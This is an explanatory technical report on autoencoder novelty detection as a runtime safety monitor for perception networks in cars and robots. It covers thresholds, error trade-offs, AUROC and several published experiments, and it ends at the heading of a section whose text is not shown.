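# Autoencoder novelty detection as a safeguard for neural networks in safety-critical systems, and its explainability limits

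## How an autoencoder checks the inputs of another neural network

Autoencoder novelty detection is a method for detecting when a neural network receives an input unlike its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting those weights until the function gives good answers on a large set of examples. Such networks find pedestrians in camera images, read traffic signs and steer vehicles. They work well on inputs that resemble the training examples but can fail on others. These failures are often impossible to recognize from the output alone, because a wrong answer has the same form as a right one.

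The method adds a second network, an autoencoder, to check the inputs of the first, which is called the guarded network. The autoencoder compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it. Its developers train it only on familiar data, so it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. When the difference between an input and its rebuilt version (the reconstruction error) is large, the autoencoder raises an alarm, and the machine can switch to a simpler and safer behaviour. This report uses "novelty detection" for what much of the literature calls out-of-distribution detection.

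### Why the guarded network's own confidence is not enough

Consider a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Suppose it knows forty traffic signs. For any image x it computes forty raw scores, f₁(x) to f₄₀(x), and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₄₀))

The classifier picks the sign with the largest p_k, and engineers commonly read that value as the network's confidence. A photograph of a cow yields forty positive numbers that sum to one, just as a photograph of a stop sign does. There is no "none of the above" option, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, so every input must be assigned to some class. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise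 the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats every input as a cat or a dog.

The classifier may give the cow a high confidence for one sign instead of spreading a low confidence evenly over all forty. Softmax only measures how far one raw score exceeds the others and does not compare the input with the training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings on this point that go back to 2016. Developers have long relied on low confidence to identify unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says it was once common to set a minimum probability and treat anything below it as unknown.

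*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network's softmax confidence approach 100 percent. ReLU units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions plus constants. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each raw score then changes at its own constant rate as α grows, so the gap between the highest score and the rest widens without limit and the confidence approaches 100 percent. With two classes and raw scores of 2α and α, for example, the confidence is 73 percent at α = 1 and 99.3 percent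 at α = 5.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits and so cannot go off to infinity. Their measurements are more relevant here. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95 percent on new images from those classes and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, repeated the measurement with an ordinary classifier and found 98 percent on familiar images, 84 percent on house numbers and 86 percent on CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred other classes.

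These averages are lower for novel images than for familiar ones, so confidence gives some information about novelty. However, a confidence of 90 percent on a single answer is not enough to conclude that the network was trained on similar inputs.

### Encoder, latent space and decoder

An autoencoder reconstructs its input rather than classifying it. It consists of an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and produces a shorter list z, called the code. The space of all possible codes is the latent space. The decoder takes the code and produces x̂, another list of n numbers, which should match x as closely as possible.

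During training, the computer calculates the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between each input and its reconstruction, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. It then adjusts the weights of both functions in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average squared distance over the training set. Nobody has to label the images, since the correct output for each input is the input itself.

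The short code helps the autoencoder distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the code were as long as the input, the encoder and decoder could copy every number, and the autoencoder would rebuild any input perfectly, familiar or not. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers. A code of 64 numbers cannot hold an arbitrary image of that size, so training adjusts the weights to capture regularities in the training images. In road scenes, for example, these might be that lane markings converge and the sky is brighter than the asphalt. The autoencoder should therefore distort an image that lacks those regularities.

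After training, the developers freeze the weights and use the error as a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/n)‖x − x̂‖²

This is the mean squared error per number. Dividing by n only keeps scores comparable between inputs of different sizes, and some authors leave it out. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of novelty detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) state the premise behind the score, which is that a model trained only on normal data rebuilds normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones. This is an assumption about what training tends to produce, because the training objective lowers the error on familiar inputs but has no term that raises it on unfamiliar ones. Mittag and colleagues add that an expressive autoencoder sometimes rebuilds novel inputs with low error, and that the score should not be read as a calibrated probability. A score of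 0.04, for example, does not mean a 4 percent chance that the input is novel.

The autoencoder's score depends only on the input, not on the guarded network's output or weights. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish detectors built into the guarded model ("filters") from separate algorithms placed around it ("wrappers"). An autoencoder that checks inputs from outside is a wrapper, so developers can add one without retraining the guarded network. However, its score contains no information about which inputs that network handles badly.

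### An example with two numbers

The smallest useful autoencoder works on inputs of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂). Let all the training data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, as readings from two identical thermometers in one room would if neither had any noise. One number is then enough to describe each training point. A linear autoencoder with a single unit in its latent space can use the mean as its code:

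z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and x̂ = (z, z)

The autoencoder encodes the point (2, 2) as 2 and reconstructs it as (2, 2), so the score is 0. It also encodes (3, 1) as 2 and reconstructs it as (2, 2), but here each coordinate is off by 1, so the score is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. In general, the score is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Because it measures only the difference between the two readings, the point (100, 100) also scores 0, however far it is from the training data.

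The arithmetic is the same for an image, but the input has thousands of numbers and a curved surface replaces the line. The autoencoder maps each input to a point on this surface, which passes near the training data, and the score measures the distance between the input and that point.

### Choosing a threshold

The system decides whether an input is novel by comparing its score with a threshold τ. In Valdenegro-Toro's notation, it flags the input as novel if the score is at or above τ and otherwise accepts it as known.

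Real familiar inputs never score exactly 0, because sensors add noise and the short code loses some detail. Developers therefore place the threshold near the top of the range of errors that familiar data usually produces. One common method is to compute the score of every training input and set the threshold at a percentile, such as the value below which 99 percent of the scores fall. With 10,000 training images, a hundred would then score above the threshold. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns attacks on the data networks that connect vehicles, uses the 99th percentile by default and tests values from the 90th to the 100th.

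Another method sets the threshold at the mean of the training errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses engine sensor data, gives 2.5 as an example of the multiplier. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses 3 and says this favours catching novelties over avoiding false alarms. That is true only in comparison with an even higher threshold, since a multiplier of 3 catches fewer novelties than a multiplier of 2.5.

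Neither recipe needs examples of novel inputs, which is much of their appeal, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a car has not yet encountered. In both, however, the autoencoder's weights fit the training inputs more closely than other inputs of the same kind. Errors on familiar data not used in training therefore tend to be a little larger, and more than 1 percent of them may exceed a 99th-percentile threshold. Using a separate set of familiar data to set the threshold gives a more accurate estimate. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) reserve a tenth of the training material for setting thresholds, though their novelty monitors use a different score. They keep related frames on the same side of the split because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and a random split would put near-duplicates of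 the training frames into the reserved set.

### Two kinds of error, and what AUROC leaves open

At any threshold, the detector can accept a novel input as known, which is a missed novelty, or flag a known input as novel, which is a false alarm. Many papers call these mistakes "false negatives" and "false positives", but which is which varies between papers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat novel inputs as the positive class and others treat known inputs as the positive class, so two published "false positive rates" may count opposite mistakes.

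In the thermometer example, reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Suppose the readings are now noisy, and five known inputs score 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25. Five novel inputs, from a room where one thermometer is faulty, score 0.16, 0.36, 1, 2.25 and 4.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed novelties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

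No threshold removes both errors, because one known input (0.25) scores higher than one novel input (0.16). Only a better score could separate them. In theory, the best score is the ratio of an input's probability density among novel data to its density among known data, which catches the most novelties at every rate of false alarms (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). In practice, neither density is known, and reconstruction error is one of many substitutes for this ratio.

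Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs the detector flags against the share of known inputs it flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every novel input scores higher than every known one. The thermometer example has 25 pairs of one novel and one known input, and the novel input scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96.

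The figure of 0.96 applies to all three rows of the table. It describes the ranking of the scores and does not determine whether a machine should tolerate two false alarms or two missed novelties. A high value also does not rule out bad individual cases. When Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, the network's own uncertainty separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing pictures received very low uncertainty.

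Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the threshold a "safety-critical design choice". In one of their experiments, a detector computed its score from the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set so that 5 percent of familiar images caused false alarms. The detector missed 4.3 percent of the novel images from one collection, 11.4 percent from a second and 50.9 percent from a third, which contained house numbers, even though the AUROC for the third was 0.90. Lowering the threshold cut the misses on house numbers to 17 percent but raised false alarms to nearly 20 percent. The same trade-off applies to a threshold on any score, including reconstruction error, which this experiment did not use.

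*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, at thresholds that caught 90 percent of the unusual frames. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour. At ten frames per second, or 36,000 frames an hour, that is close to a constant alarm. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found a problem with the test data. One detector missed 5 percent of novel images in the test as usually reported but 35 percent in a held-out test, with the threshold set by the same rule in both. A developer who wants to know how a detector will behave on the road therefore needs its false-alarm and miss rates at the chosen threshold, measured on kinds of novelty that were not used to tune it.

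### What counts as novel on a road

So far, "novel" has meant unlike the training data, which covers several different situations. One is a change in appearance, as when a car with a vision network trained on daytime images drives at night. The network must still recognize stop signs, but nearly every pixel differs. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Fog and a blurred lens also cause it.

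A semantic novelty is an input whose meaning is new for the task, such as a type of traffic sign that is absent from the training set of the car's classifier. The photograph may be sharp and well lit and may closely resemble photographs of known signs, but none of the classifier's possible answers is correct.

The third situation concerns the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the developers intend the system to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads whose owner imports it to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different. The safety claims for the car hold only inside its domain, so they do not apply in Britain, whether or not the camera images look unusual.

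The domain and the training data have different boundaries. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare sign that occurs in only a few training images. It lies inside the domain, since the car ought to recognise it, but the network may never have learned it. Conversely, a system approved for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour leaves its domain at 80, but a single camera frame may not show this. Because an autoencoder compares inputs with the training data rather than the specification, conditions such as speed need separate, much simpler checks.

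Researchers disagree about which of these situations should trigger an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention in image research, under which a detector should flag only new classes. Known classes under strange lighting still count as known, because a good classifier should recognise them. Hodge and colleagues, as safety engineers, want monitoring to cover both cases. They also note that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a sign it has never seen. A reconstruction score alone cannot distinguish the two, because fog and an unknown sign can produce the same score.

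Novel inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Far novelties are very unlike the training data, such as a picture of a fabric texture given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near novelties lie close to the boundary of the training data, and detectors confuse them with known inputs much more easily. Near novelties, such as an unfamiliar road sign among familiar ones, are often the ones that matter in traffic.

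### From alarm to fallback

In a vehicle, the detector is part of a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates and can trigger a safe reaction. Each camera frame goes to the guarded network and the autoencoder at the same time. The guarded network computes its answer while the autoencoder rebuilds the frame and computes the score. If the score is below the threshold, the vehicle uses the answer. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system rejects the answer, defers the decision or checks the answer further. Advani and colleagues list these three options.

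The response to an alarm depends on the machine. The monitor may prompt a human operator to take over, or switch to a simpler and safer fallback behaviour, such as slowing down and keeping a longer distance. Mittag and colleagues describe the equivalent for learned control programs as a return to a safe controller. Hodge and colleagues stress that these responses shape the design of the whole system from the start, because an alarm is useless if it cannot change what the vehicle does. They ask developers to specify the detector's required error rates as numbers, because a phrase like "a robust detector" does not set a target.

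At ten frames per second, a 1 percent false alarm rate on familiar frames produces 360 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. A designer can require several high scores in a row before the vehicle reacts, which suppresses isolated errors but delays the response to a real novelty. Some changes are too gradual to detect in any single frame. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot, and advise monitoring over several time spans. If a change lasts, both the autoencoder and the network it guards need new training data, and the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, needs to be revised.

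An alarm indicates that an input is unusual, but unusual inputs are not always dangerous. A vehicle can pass through an unfamiliar scene without harm, as Hodge and colleagues point out, but there is no longer evidence that it will. The alarm must also come early enough for a fallback, which needs some seconds to take effect. The monitor in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* therefore uses a simulated copy of the ship to predict its next states. The autoencoder scores those predictions, so the alarm can come before the ship reaches the unusual situation.

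## The case for the autoencoder as a safeguard

The case for putting an autoencoder in a vehicle is mostly practical. The autoencoder needs no examples of novelty, and a manufacturer can add it to an existing network. Even a fairly crude detector can be worth having if the vehicle has a slow but trustworthy way of driving to return to, because a false alarm then does little more than delay the trip.

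The evidence covers electric motors, corridors, handwritten digits and one test with a real car, and there is less of it for more complicated surroundings.

### Learning without counter-examples

In the early 1990s, most programs that learned to recognise a class of things did so by comparing examples that belonged to the class with examples that did not. In the dissertation *Concept-Learning in the Absence of Counter-Examples*, Japkowicz argued that counter-examples are scarce and difficult to gather for some engineering problems, so a program for such problems should learn from members of the class alone.

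Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, built a system of this kind called Hippo. They trained an autoencoder to rebuild members of the class and expected it to rebuild everything else badly. The design followed Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory. Japkowicz and colleagues compared Hippo with C4.5, a well-known program that builds a decision tree from examples of both members and non-members.

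Electric motors show why the idea appealed to engineers. Recordings of healthy motors are easy to collect, but recording faulty ones means waiting for faults or breaking motors on purpose. A team at Siemens Corporate Research that included Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso trained an autoencoder on spectra from a healthy motor, which give the strength of a signal at each frequency. In laboratory tests, the reconstruction error was small for healthy motors and larger for a motor with a fault, and the team used this difference to build a monitoring system that warns of imminent failures. Motors are an easy case, though, because their healthy recordings resemble one another, while images from a moving vehicle vary far more even when nothing is wrong.

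### A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

Two decades later, Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), applied the method to a robot that steered by camera. The goal was for the robot to cross an unmapped environment as quickly as possible. Most practical planners for this task consider only actions that keep the robot inside the area it has already observed. This is safe but slow, because the robot has to approach every blind corner as if a wall stood behind it. Richter's robot used training examples to estimate how likely a collision was for actions that went beyond its view, so it could take a corner at speed where corridors usually continue past the corner.

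In types of environment for which it had plenty of training data, an early version by Richter and Vega-Brown was 80 percent faster than a planner constrained to guarantee safety. It reached more than 8 metres per second in cluttered indoor spaces. Its estimates combined the training data with a cautious starting assumption. Where little of the data was relevant, the estimates relied mostly on this assumption, so the robot went back to moving cautiously without a separate detector.

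Deep neural networks lack this built-in caution, so when Richter and Roy switched to a deep network that predicted collisions from camera images in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), they added an autoencoder. The robot plans with the network's predictions if the autoencoder rebuilds the current image with a small error, and otherwise returns to the cautious prior behaviour.

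*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) sets the threshold at a high percentile of the errors on the training images. Japkowicz and colleagues had based theirs on the largest error on any single training example. A percentile is more robust, because one odd training image can no longer raise the threshold for every later input.

In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50 percent faster than a safe baseline policy. In novel ones, it reverted to the cautious behaviour and collected more training data, which it labelled without human help. Richter reports that the system can start with no training, in which case every environment is novel at first and more become familiar with experience.

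The robot also shows that a good fallback can make frequent false alarms tolerable. Suppose a stretch of corridor takes 60 seconds at the baseline speed and 40 seconds at a speed 50 percent higher. If false alarms slow the robot to the baseline speed over a fifth of the distance, it needs 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 seconds, ignoring time spent braking and accelerating. That is still 36 percent faster than the baseline. Because a missed novelty can send the robot into a wall at full speed, the designer of such a system can set a low threshold and accept the additional false alarms.

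Richter and Roy conclude that they can deploy the system in any environment "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". That is true only if the autoencoder catches the novelties that matter, which was easy in their setting. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, note that Richter and Roy described their environment as highly structured and not representative of real driving. In hallways, an autoencoder can come close to memorising the training images, so images from a different kind of place stand out.

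### Digits missing from the training set

Richter and Roy also tested their detector on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. After training on the digits, the autoencoder flagged letters in unusual typefaces as novel. Rausch and colleagues, at Clausthal University of Technology, began by repeating this test. Their autoencoder took the 784 pixel values of an image, passed them through three layers of 50 units each and produced 784 output values. They trained it on 30,000 digits and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. The autoencoder accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters.

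They suspected that the letters were too easy, because a printed letter differs from a handwritten digit in its whole visual structure. On the road, two situations can look almost alike but call for opposite actions. They give the example of two similar pictures of a zebra crossing, where the car may drive on in one but must stop for pedestrians in the other.

To test this kind of novelty, Rausch and colleagues trained the autoencoder on every digit except 2, 3 and 5, then tested it on 100 images of those three. The missing digits were new in meaning but consisted of the same sort of pen strokes as the others. The plain autoencoder classified 83 of the 100 images as known. It still distinguished letters from digits about as well as before.

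For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same seven digits and counted an image as novel when no class had a probability above 0.99. This classifier missed only 14 of the unknown digits and raised 3 false alarms on 100 known digits, but it missed 69 of the 100 letters. It therefore failed on the images that looked least like its training data, much as the classifier of Hein and colleagues was overconfident about house numbers. The autoencoder instead failed on the images that looked most similar to the training data.

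### Three rules for the shape of the autoencoder

Rausch and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the size of the latent space. Fifty numbers leave plenty of room to describe pen strokes in general, and an autoencoder that can describe strokes can redraw a 3 without ever having trained on one. They wanted a code so short that it could hold little more than the identity of a known class. Their first rule therefore limits f, the number of units in the middle layer, according to n, the number of known classes:

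⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ f ≤ n

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The lower limit is the number of binary digits needed to give each class its own code, and the upper limit allows one unit per class. For seven classes, log₂ 7 is about 2.8, so the middle layer should have between 3 and 7 units.

The reasoning is suggestive but not a proof. Each unit holds a continuous number, so seven units can encode much more than which of seven digits an image shows, including the digit's slant or the thickness of its strokes. The rule doesn't prevent some combination of values from producing a passable 3.

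The second rule limits l, the total number of layers including input and output:

2⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1 + 2 ≤ l ≤ 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 + 2

For seven classes, this gives 7 to 9 layers. An autoencoder with a single middle layer and the same number of layers on each side has an odd number of layers, so it must have either 7 or 9.

The third rule makes the layers in between shrink roughly exponentially from the input towards the middle and grow the same way towards the output. The narrowing is meant to make the encoder discard irrelevant detail quickly. The limits on each layer's width are powers of two. For 784 inputs and seven layers, the formula allows 512 to 1,024 units in the first hidden layer and 128 to 512 in the second.

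Rausch and colleagues first shrank the middle layer from 50 units to 7 and kept the 50-unit layers on either side. This network met the first rule but not the second, since it had only five layers. It missed fewer unknown digits than the plain autoencoder but did no better than the classifier. They then searched the shapes that all three rules allow. The best had hidden layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 units, with the outer layers at their lower limits and the middle layer at its upper limit. It missed 8 of the 100 unknown digits.

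That is a large improvement on 83, but the two autoencoders had different false alarm rates. The plain one flagged almost no known digits, while the new one flagged 8 of 100. Rausch and colleagues do not report how many unknown digits the plain one would have missed at an 8 percent false alarm rate, so some of the gain may come from accepting more false alarms rather than from the shape of the network.

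The threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the training errors, produced 8 false alarms when about 1 was expected. The larger network had probably fitted its training images too closely, and a threshold set on separate data would have accounted for this.

The journal version, published by Rausch and colleagues in October 2021, reports 84 and 4 misses instead of 83 and 8. It adds that networks outside the rules' limits did no better than those within them.

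### Comparing labels instead of pixels

The remaining misses led Rausch and colleagues to doubt the mean squared error itself, because it weights every pixel equally, whether or not the pixel affects the meaning. If an autoencoder rebuilds an unknown 3 as an 8 by adding the missing strokes on the left, and this changes 20 pixels from 0 to 1, the score is 20/784, or about 0.026. If it rebuilds a known 8 correctly but with a slight blur, so that 200 pixels are each off by 0.35, the score is 200 × 0.35²/784, or about 0.031. The harmless blur scores higher, so any threshold that flags the false 8 also flags the blurred one.

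Their solution was to compare the classes that the guarded classifier assigns to the original input and to the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the classes match, the monitor accepts the input as known. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. The 3 in the example would pass if the classifier labelled both images as 8, but not if it labelled the original as 9 and the reconstruction as 8.

With the 512-128-7-128-512 autoencoder, this monitor caught all 100 unknown digits and all 100 letters, but false alarms on known digits rose from 8 to 20.

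| Detector | False alarms, of 100 known digits | Missed, of 100 unknown digits |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 0.99 limit | 3 | 14 |
| Plain autoencoder | close to 0 | 83 |
| Autoencoder shaped by the three rules | 8 | 8 |
| The same autoencoder, comparing labels | 20 | 0 |

The classifier assigns a label only if its probability is at least 99 percent, and Rausch and colleagues do not state what the monitor does when neither the input nor its reconstruction receives a label. The monitor could treat the two missing labels as agreement and accept the image, or it could treat a missing label as a sign of novelty, as Rausch and colleagues did when they tested the classifier alone.

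The choice affects most of the unknown digits. The classifier alone found no confident label for 86 of them. If a missing label always triggers an alarm, and both tests used the same images, the monitor would have caught those 86 without the autoencoder, and comparing each image with its reconstruction added only the other 14. For the letters, the comparison added 69. If two missing labels count as agreement, all 86 reconstructions must have received confident labels, because otherwise the monitor would have missed some of the images. That is possible, since an autoencoder trained on seven digits tends to produce images that look like those digits. The alarm is the better choice for such a monitor, because it should not accept an image when the classifier can confidently label neither the image nor its reconstruction.

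### How far the zero can be trusted

Finding zero misses in 100 images is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any true miss rate up to about 3 percent. If the true rate were 3 percent, the chance of seeing no miss in 100 independent images would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 percent. The same kind of calculation puts the true false-alarm rate between 13 and 29 percent.

Even these ranges hold only if the test images played no part in designing the detector. Rausch and colleagues experimented to find the network architecture that worked best for this detection task, and they describe only one set of unknown digits. If they used that set both to choose the architecture and to measure its performance, the measured rates are too favourable. One could check this by withholding three different digits, such as 0, 4 and 7, and testing the chosen architecture again without adjusting it.

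The monitor also depends on the classifier it guards, whereas safety engineers usually want a monitor to fail for different reasons than the system it checks. The classifier labels both the input and its reconstruction, so one flaw in its weights can affect both labels. For example, if the classifier labels anything with two loops or near-loops as an 8, it will label both an unknown 3 and its reconstruction as an 8, and the monitor will accept the image. The monitor will also accept a novel input whenever the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, as theorists have proved it can, because the classifier then receives nearly the same image twice.

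A simpler monitor might do almost as well. It would raise an alarm if either the classifier's highest probability was below 0.99 or the reshaped autoencoder's error was above its threshold. This monitor would miss only the unknown digits that both detectors miss, which is at most 8, or about 1 if the two sets of misses were independent. It would raise at most 3 + 8 = 11 false alarms, about half of the 20 for label comparison. Rausch and colleagues did not test this combination, so their results do not show how much the second pass through the classifier adds.

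They accept the 20 false alarms because they consider false alarms less critical for safety than missed novelties. That is plainly right for Richter and Roy's robot, but less clear for a car whose only reaction is an emergency stop, since braking hard on a motorway without cause can lead to a collision. At ten frames per second, a false alarm rate of 20 percent means 7,200 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving.

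The evidence that a plain autoencoder misses semantic novelty is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. Sampling error cannot explain 83 misses in 100, and nobody tuned the plain autoencoder to fail. The evidence for the remedy comes from one choice of missing digits. A doctoral student new to the group reproduced all the experiments, which makes a programming mistake less likely but does not show that the results hold for other images. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that digits differ from road scenes and that their rules need far more testing.

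*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* tested several autoencoders and training settings on two simulated driving datasets, with and without colour. Some autoencoders detected semantic anomalies well, but performance varied between experiments. The study concludes that the method needs further work with other cases and real data before anyone can safely use it in cars.

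### Using what the guarded network attends to

Comparing labels is a simple way to bring the guarded network into the detector. Chen and colleagues had gone further a year earlier, with a network that steers a car. They argue that a detector based only on an image's appearance may reject an unusual image that the network would handle well, or accept an ordinary-looking image for which the network steers badly. In one example, an alteration too small to see changed the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees.

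Their detector uses a saliency map, an image that shows which pixels contributed most to the guarded network's output. They first checked that such maps reflect what the network has learned. In a network trained on real steering angles, the map picked out features such as the edge of the lane, while a network trained on random angles produced no meaningful map.

The detector is a second neural network with two inputs. One is the saliency map, and the other is a list of ten numbers from the guarded network's last hidden layer, from which that network computes the steering angle. From these the detector estimates how far the steering angle will be from the correct one:

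n(x) ≈ |y − p(x)|

Here p(x) is the predicted angle and y is the angle the human driver chose, which is available during training but not on the road. If the map highlights lane edges that curve left while the ten numbers correspond to driving straight, the combination is unlike the correct cases in training, and the estimate should be high. The system flags an image as novel if n(x) is above the 99th percentile of its values on the training images.

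Chen and colleagues trained the two networks side by side. After each step on ordinary images, they altered the same images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the guarded network's error:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the guarded network's error, ∇ₓJ is the rate at which that error changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the shift. The detector was also trained on the altered images, but the guarded network was not, so its steering was unaffected.

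In tests on three collections of driving images, with each treated in turn as the familiar one, the new detector did about as well as autoencoders at recognising when an image came from a different collection. In one case, a plain autoencoder trained on real roads in California failed to flag images from an indoor track for model cars. The track was so much plainer than the roads that the autoencoder reconstructed its images with less error than the training images.

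The difference was clearer for altered images. The autoencoders' errors on images altered by the gradient method overlapped heavily with their errors on ordinary images, while the new detector's estimates rose with the size of the alteration. The new detector had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the same type of alteration. A second test, in which Chen and colleagues brightened the images as strong sunlight might, is more convincing because that change was absent from training. The guarded network's steering error and the new detector's estimate both grew, but the autoencoders' reconstruction errors did not reflect the change.

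The more relevant detector lacks some of the plain autoencoder's practical advantages. It needs labelled steering angles and deliberately altered images, so it no longer learns from familiar inputs alone. When Chen and colleagues trained the detector after the guarded network was finished, it separated altered images from ordinary ones less clearly, which they attribute to the smaller variety of errors available during training. They also say the method offers no firm guarantee for all types of novelty.

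It also estimates the likely steering error instead of how unusual the image is. Driving-simulator tests have since examined how often unusual images and steering errors occur together.

### The dependability cage and a car in a parking lot

Rausch and colleagues designed their autoencoder as part of a larger safety architecture, which the Clausthal group calls the dependability cage. It places two runtime monitors around an automated driving system. One checks whether the system's behaviour meets its safety requirements. The other, which uses the autoencoder, checks whether the current situation resembles those from development and testing. If either monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle moves to a safer state and records its sensor data, which engineers can use for further training.

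The behaviour monitor reached vehicles before the novelty monitor did. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) tested the architecture for parcel delivery with a model car and a full-size vehicle. Their monitor used laser scanners to look for obstacles in a zone that depended on speed and steering angle. It also rejected camera images that were too blurred, a check that can catch a dirty lens. An alarm could trigger emergency braking, after which only a human safety driver could release the brake. The project did not implement the novelty monitor, and the blur check cannot detect when a sharp image shows something new.

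*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026) reports the group's car test with both monitors. They fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and laser scanners and drove it in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. To test the behaviour monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the laser-scanner network assigned it to no vehicle class. The monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

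In the test of the novelty monitor, an actor lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained pedestrians but none in this position. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The group then retrained the perception network with the recording and repeated the test. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

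The test ran the full cycle that supporters of the method have in mind, from alarm to safe reaction to new training data, on a real car. Its second half also rules out the possibility that the monitor simply raised an alarm at everything in the first. But Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed novelties or false alarms. They name autoencoders and GANomaly, a related method that trains competing networks, as suitable detectors but don't specify which ran in the car, so the test is stronger evidence for the architecture than for the autoencoder.

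The repeat run took place in the same setting as the recording, so it does not show that the retrained network would recognise a different person lying on a different road at dusk. This is worth testing because retraining can also remove an alarm that the car still needs. If the novelty monitor learns to accept people lying on the ground in general, but the perception network learns to recognise only the person in the recording, the next such person will cause a failure without a warning.

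As an alternative to stopping after a novelty alarm, the car is also designed to switch from the neural networks to a simpler system that learns nothing from data. This fallback groups laser scanner points into clusters and fits fixed shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It would let the car continue under restrictions instead of braking at every alarm, which is what kept the consequences of false alarms small for Richter and Roy's robot. Aslam and colleagues did not test the switch. A person lying on the ground would have been a demanding first test, since a system that represents pedestrians as upright cylinders might not recognise one there either.

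## The case that reconstruction error is an unreliable sign of novelty

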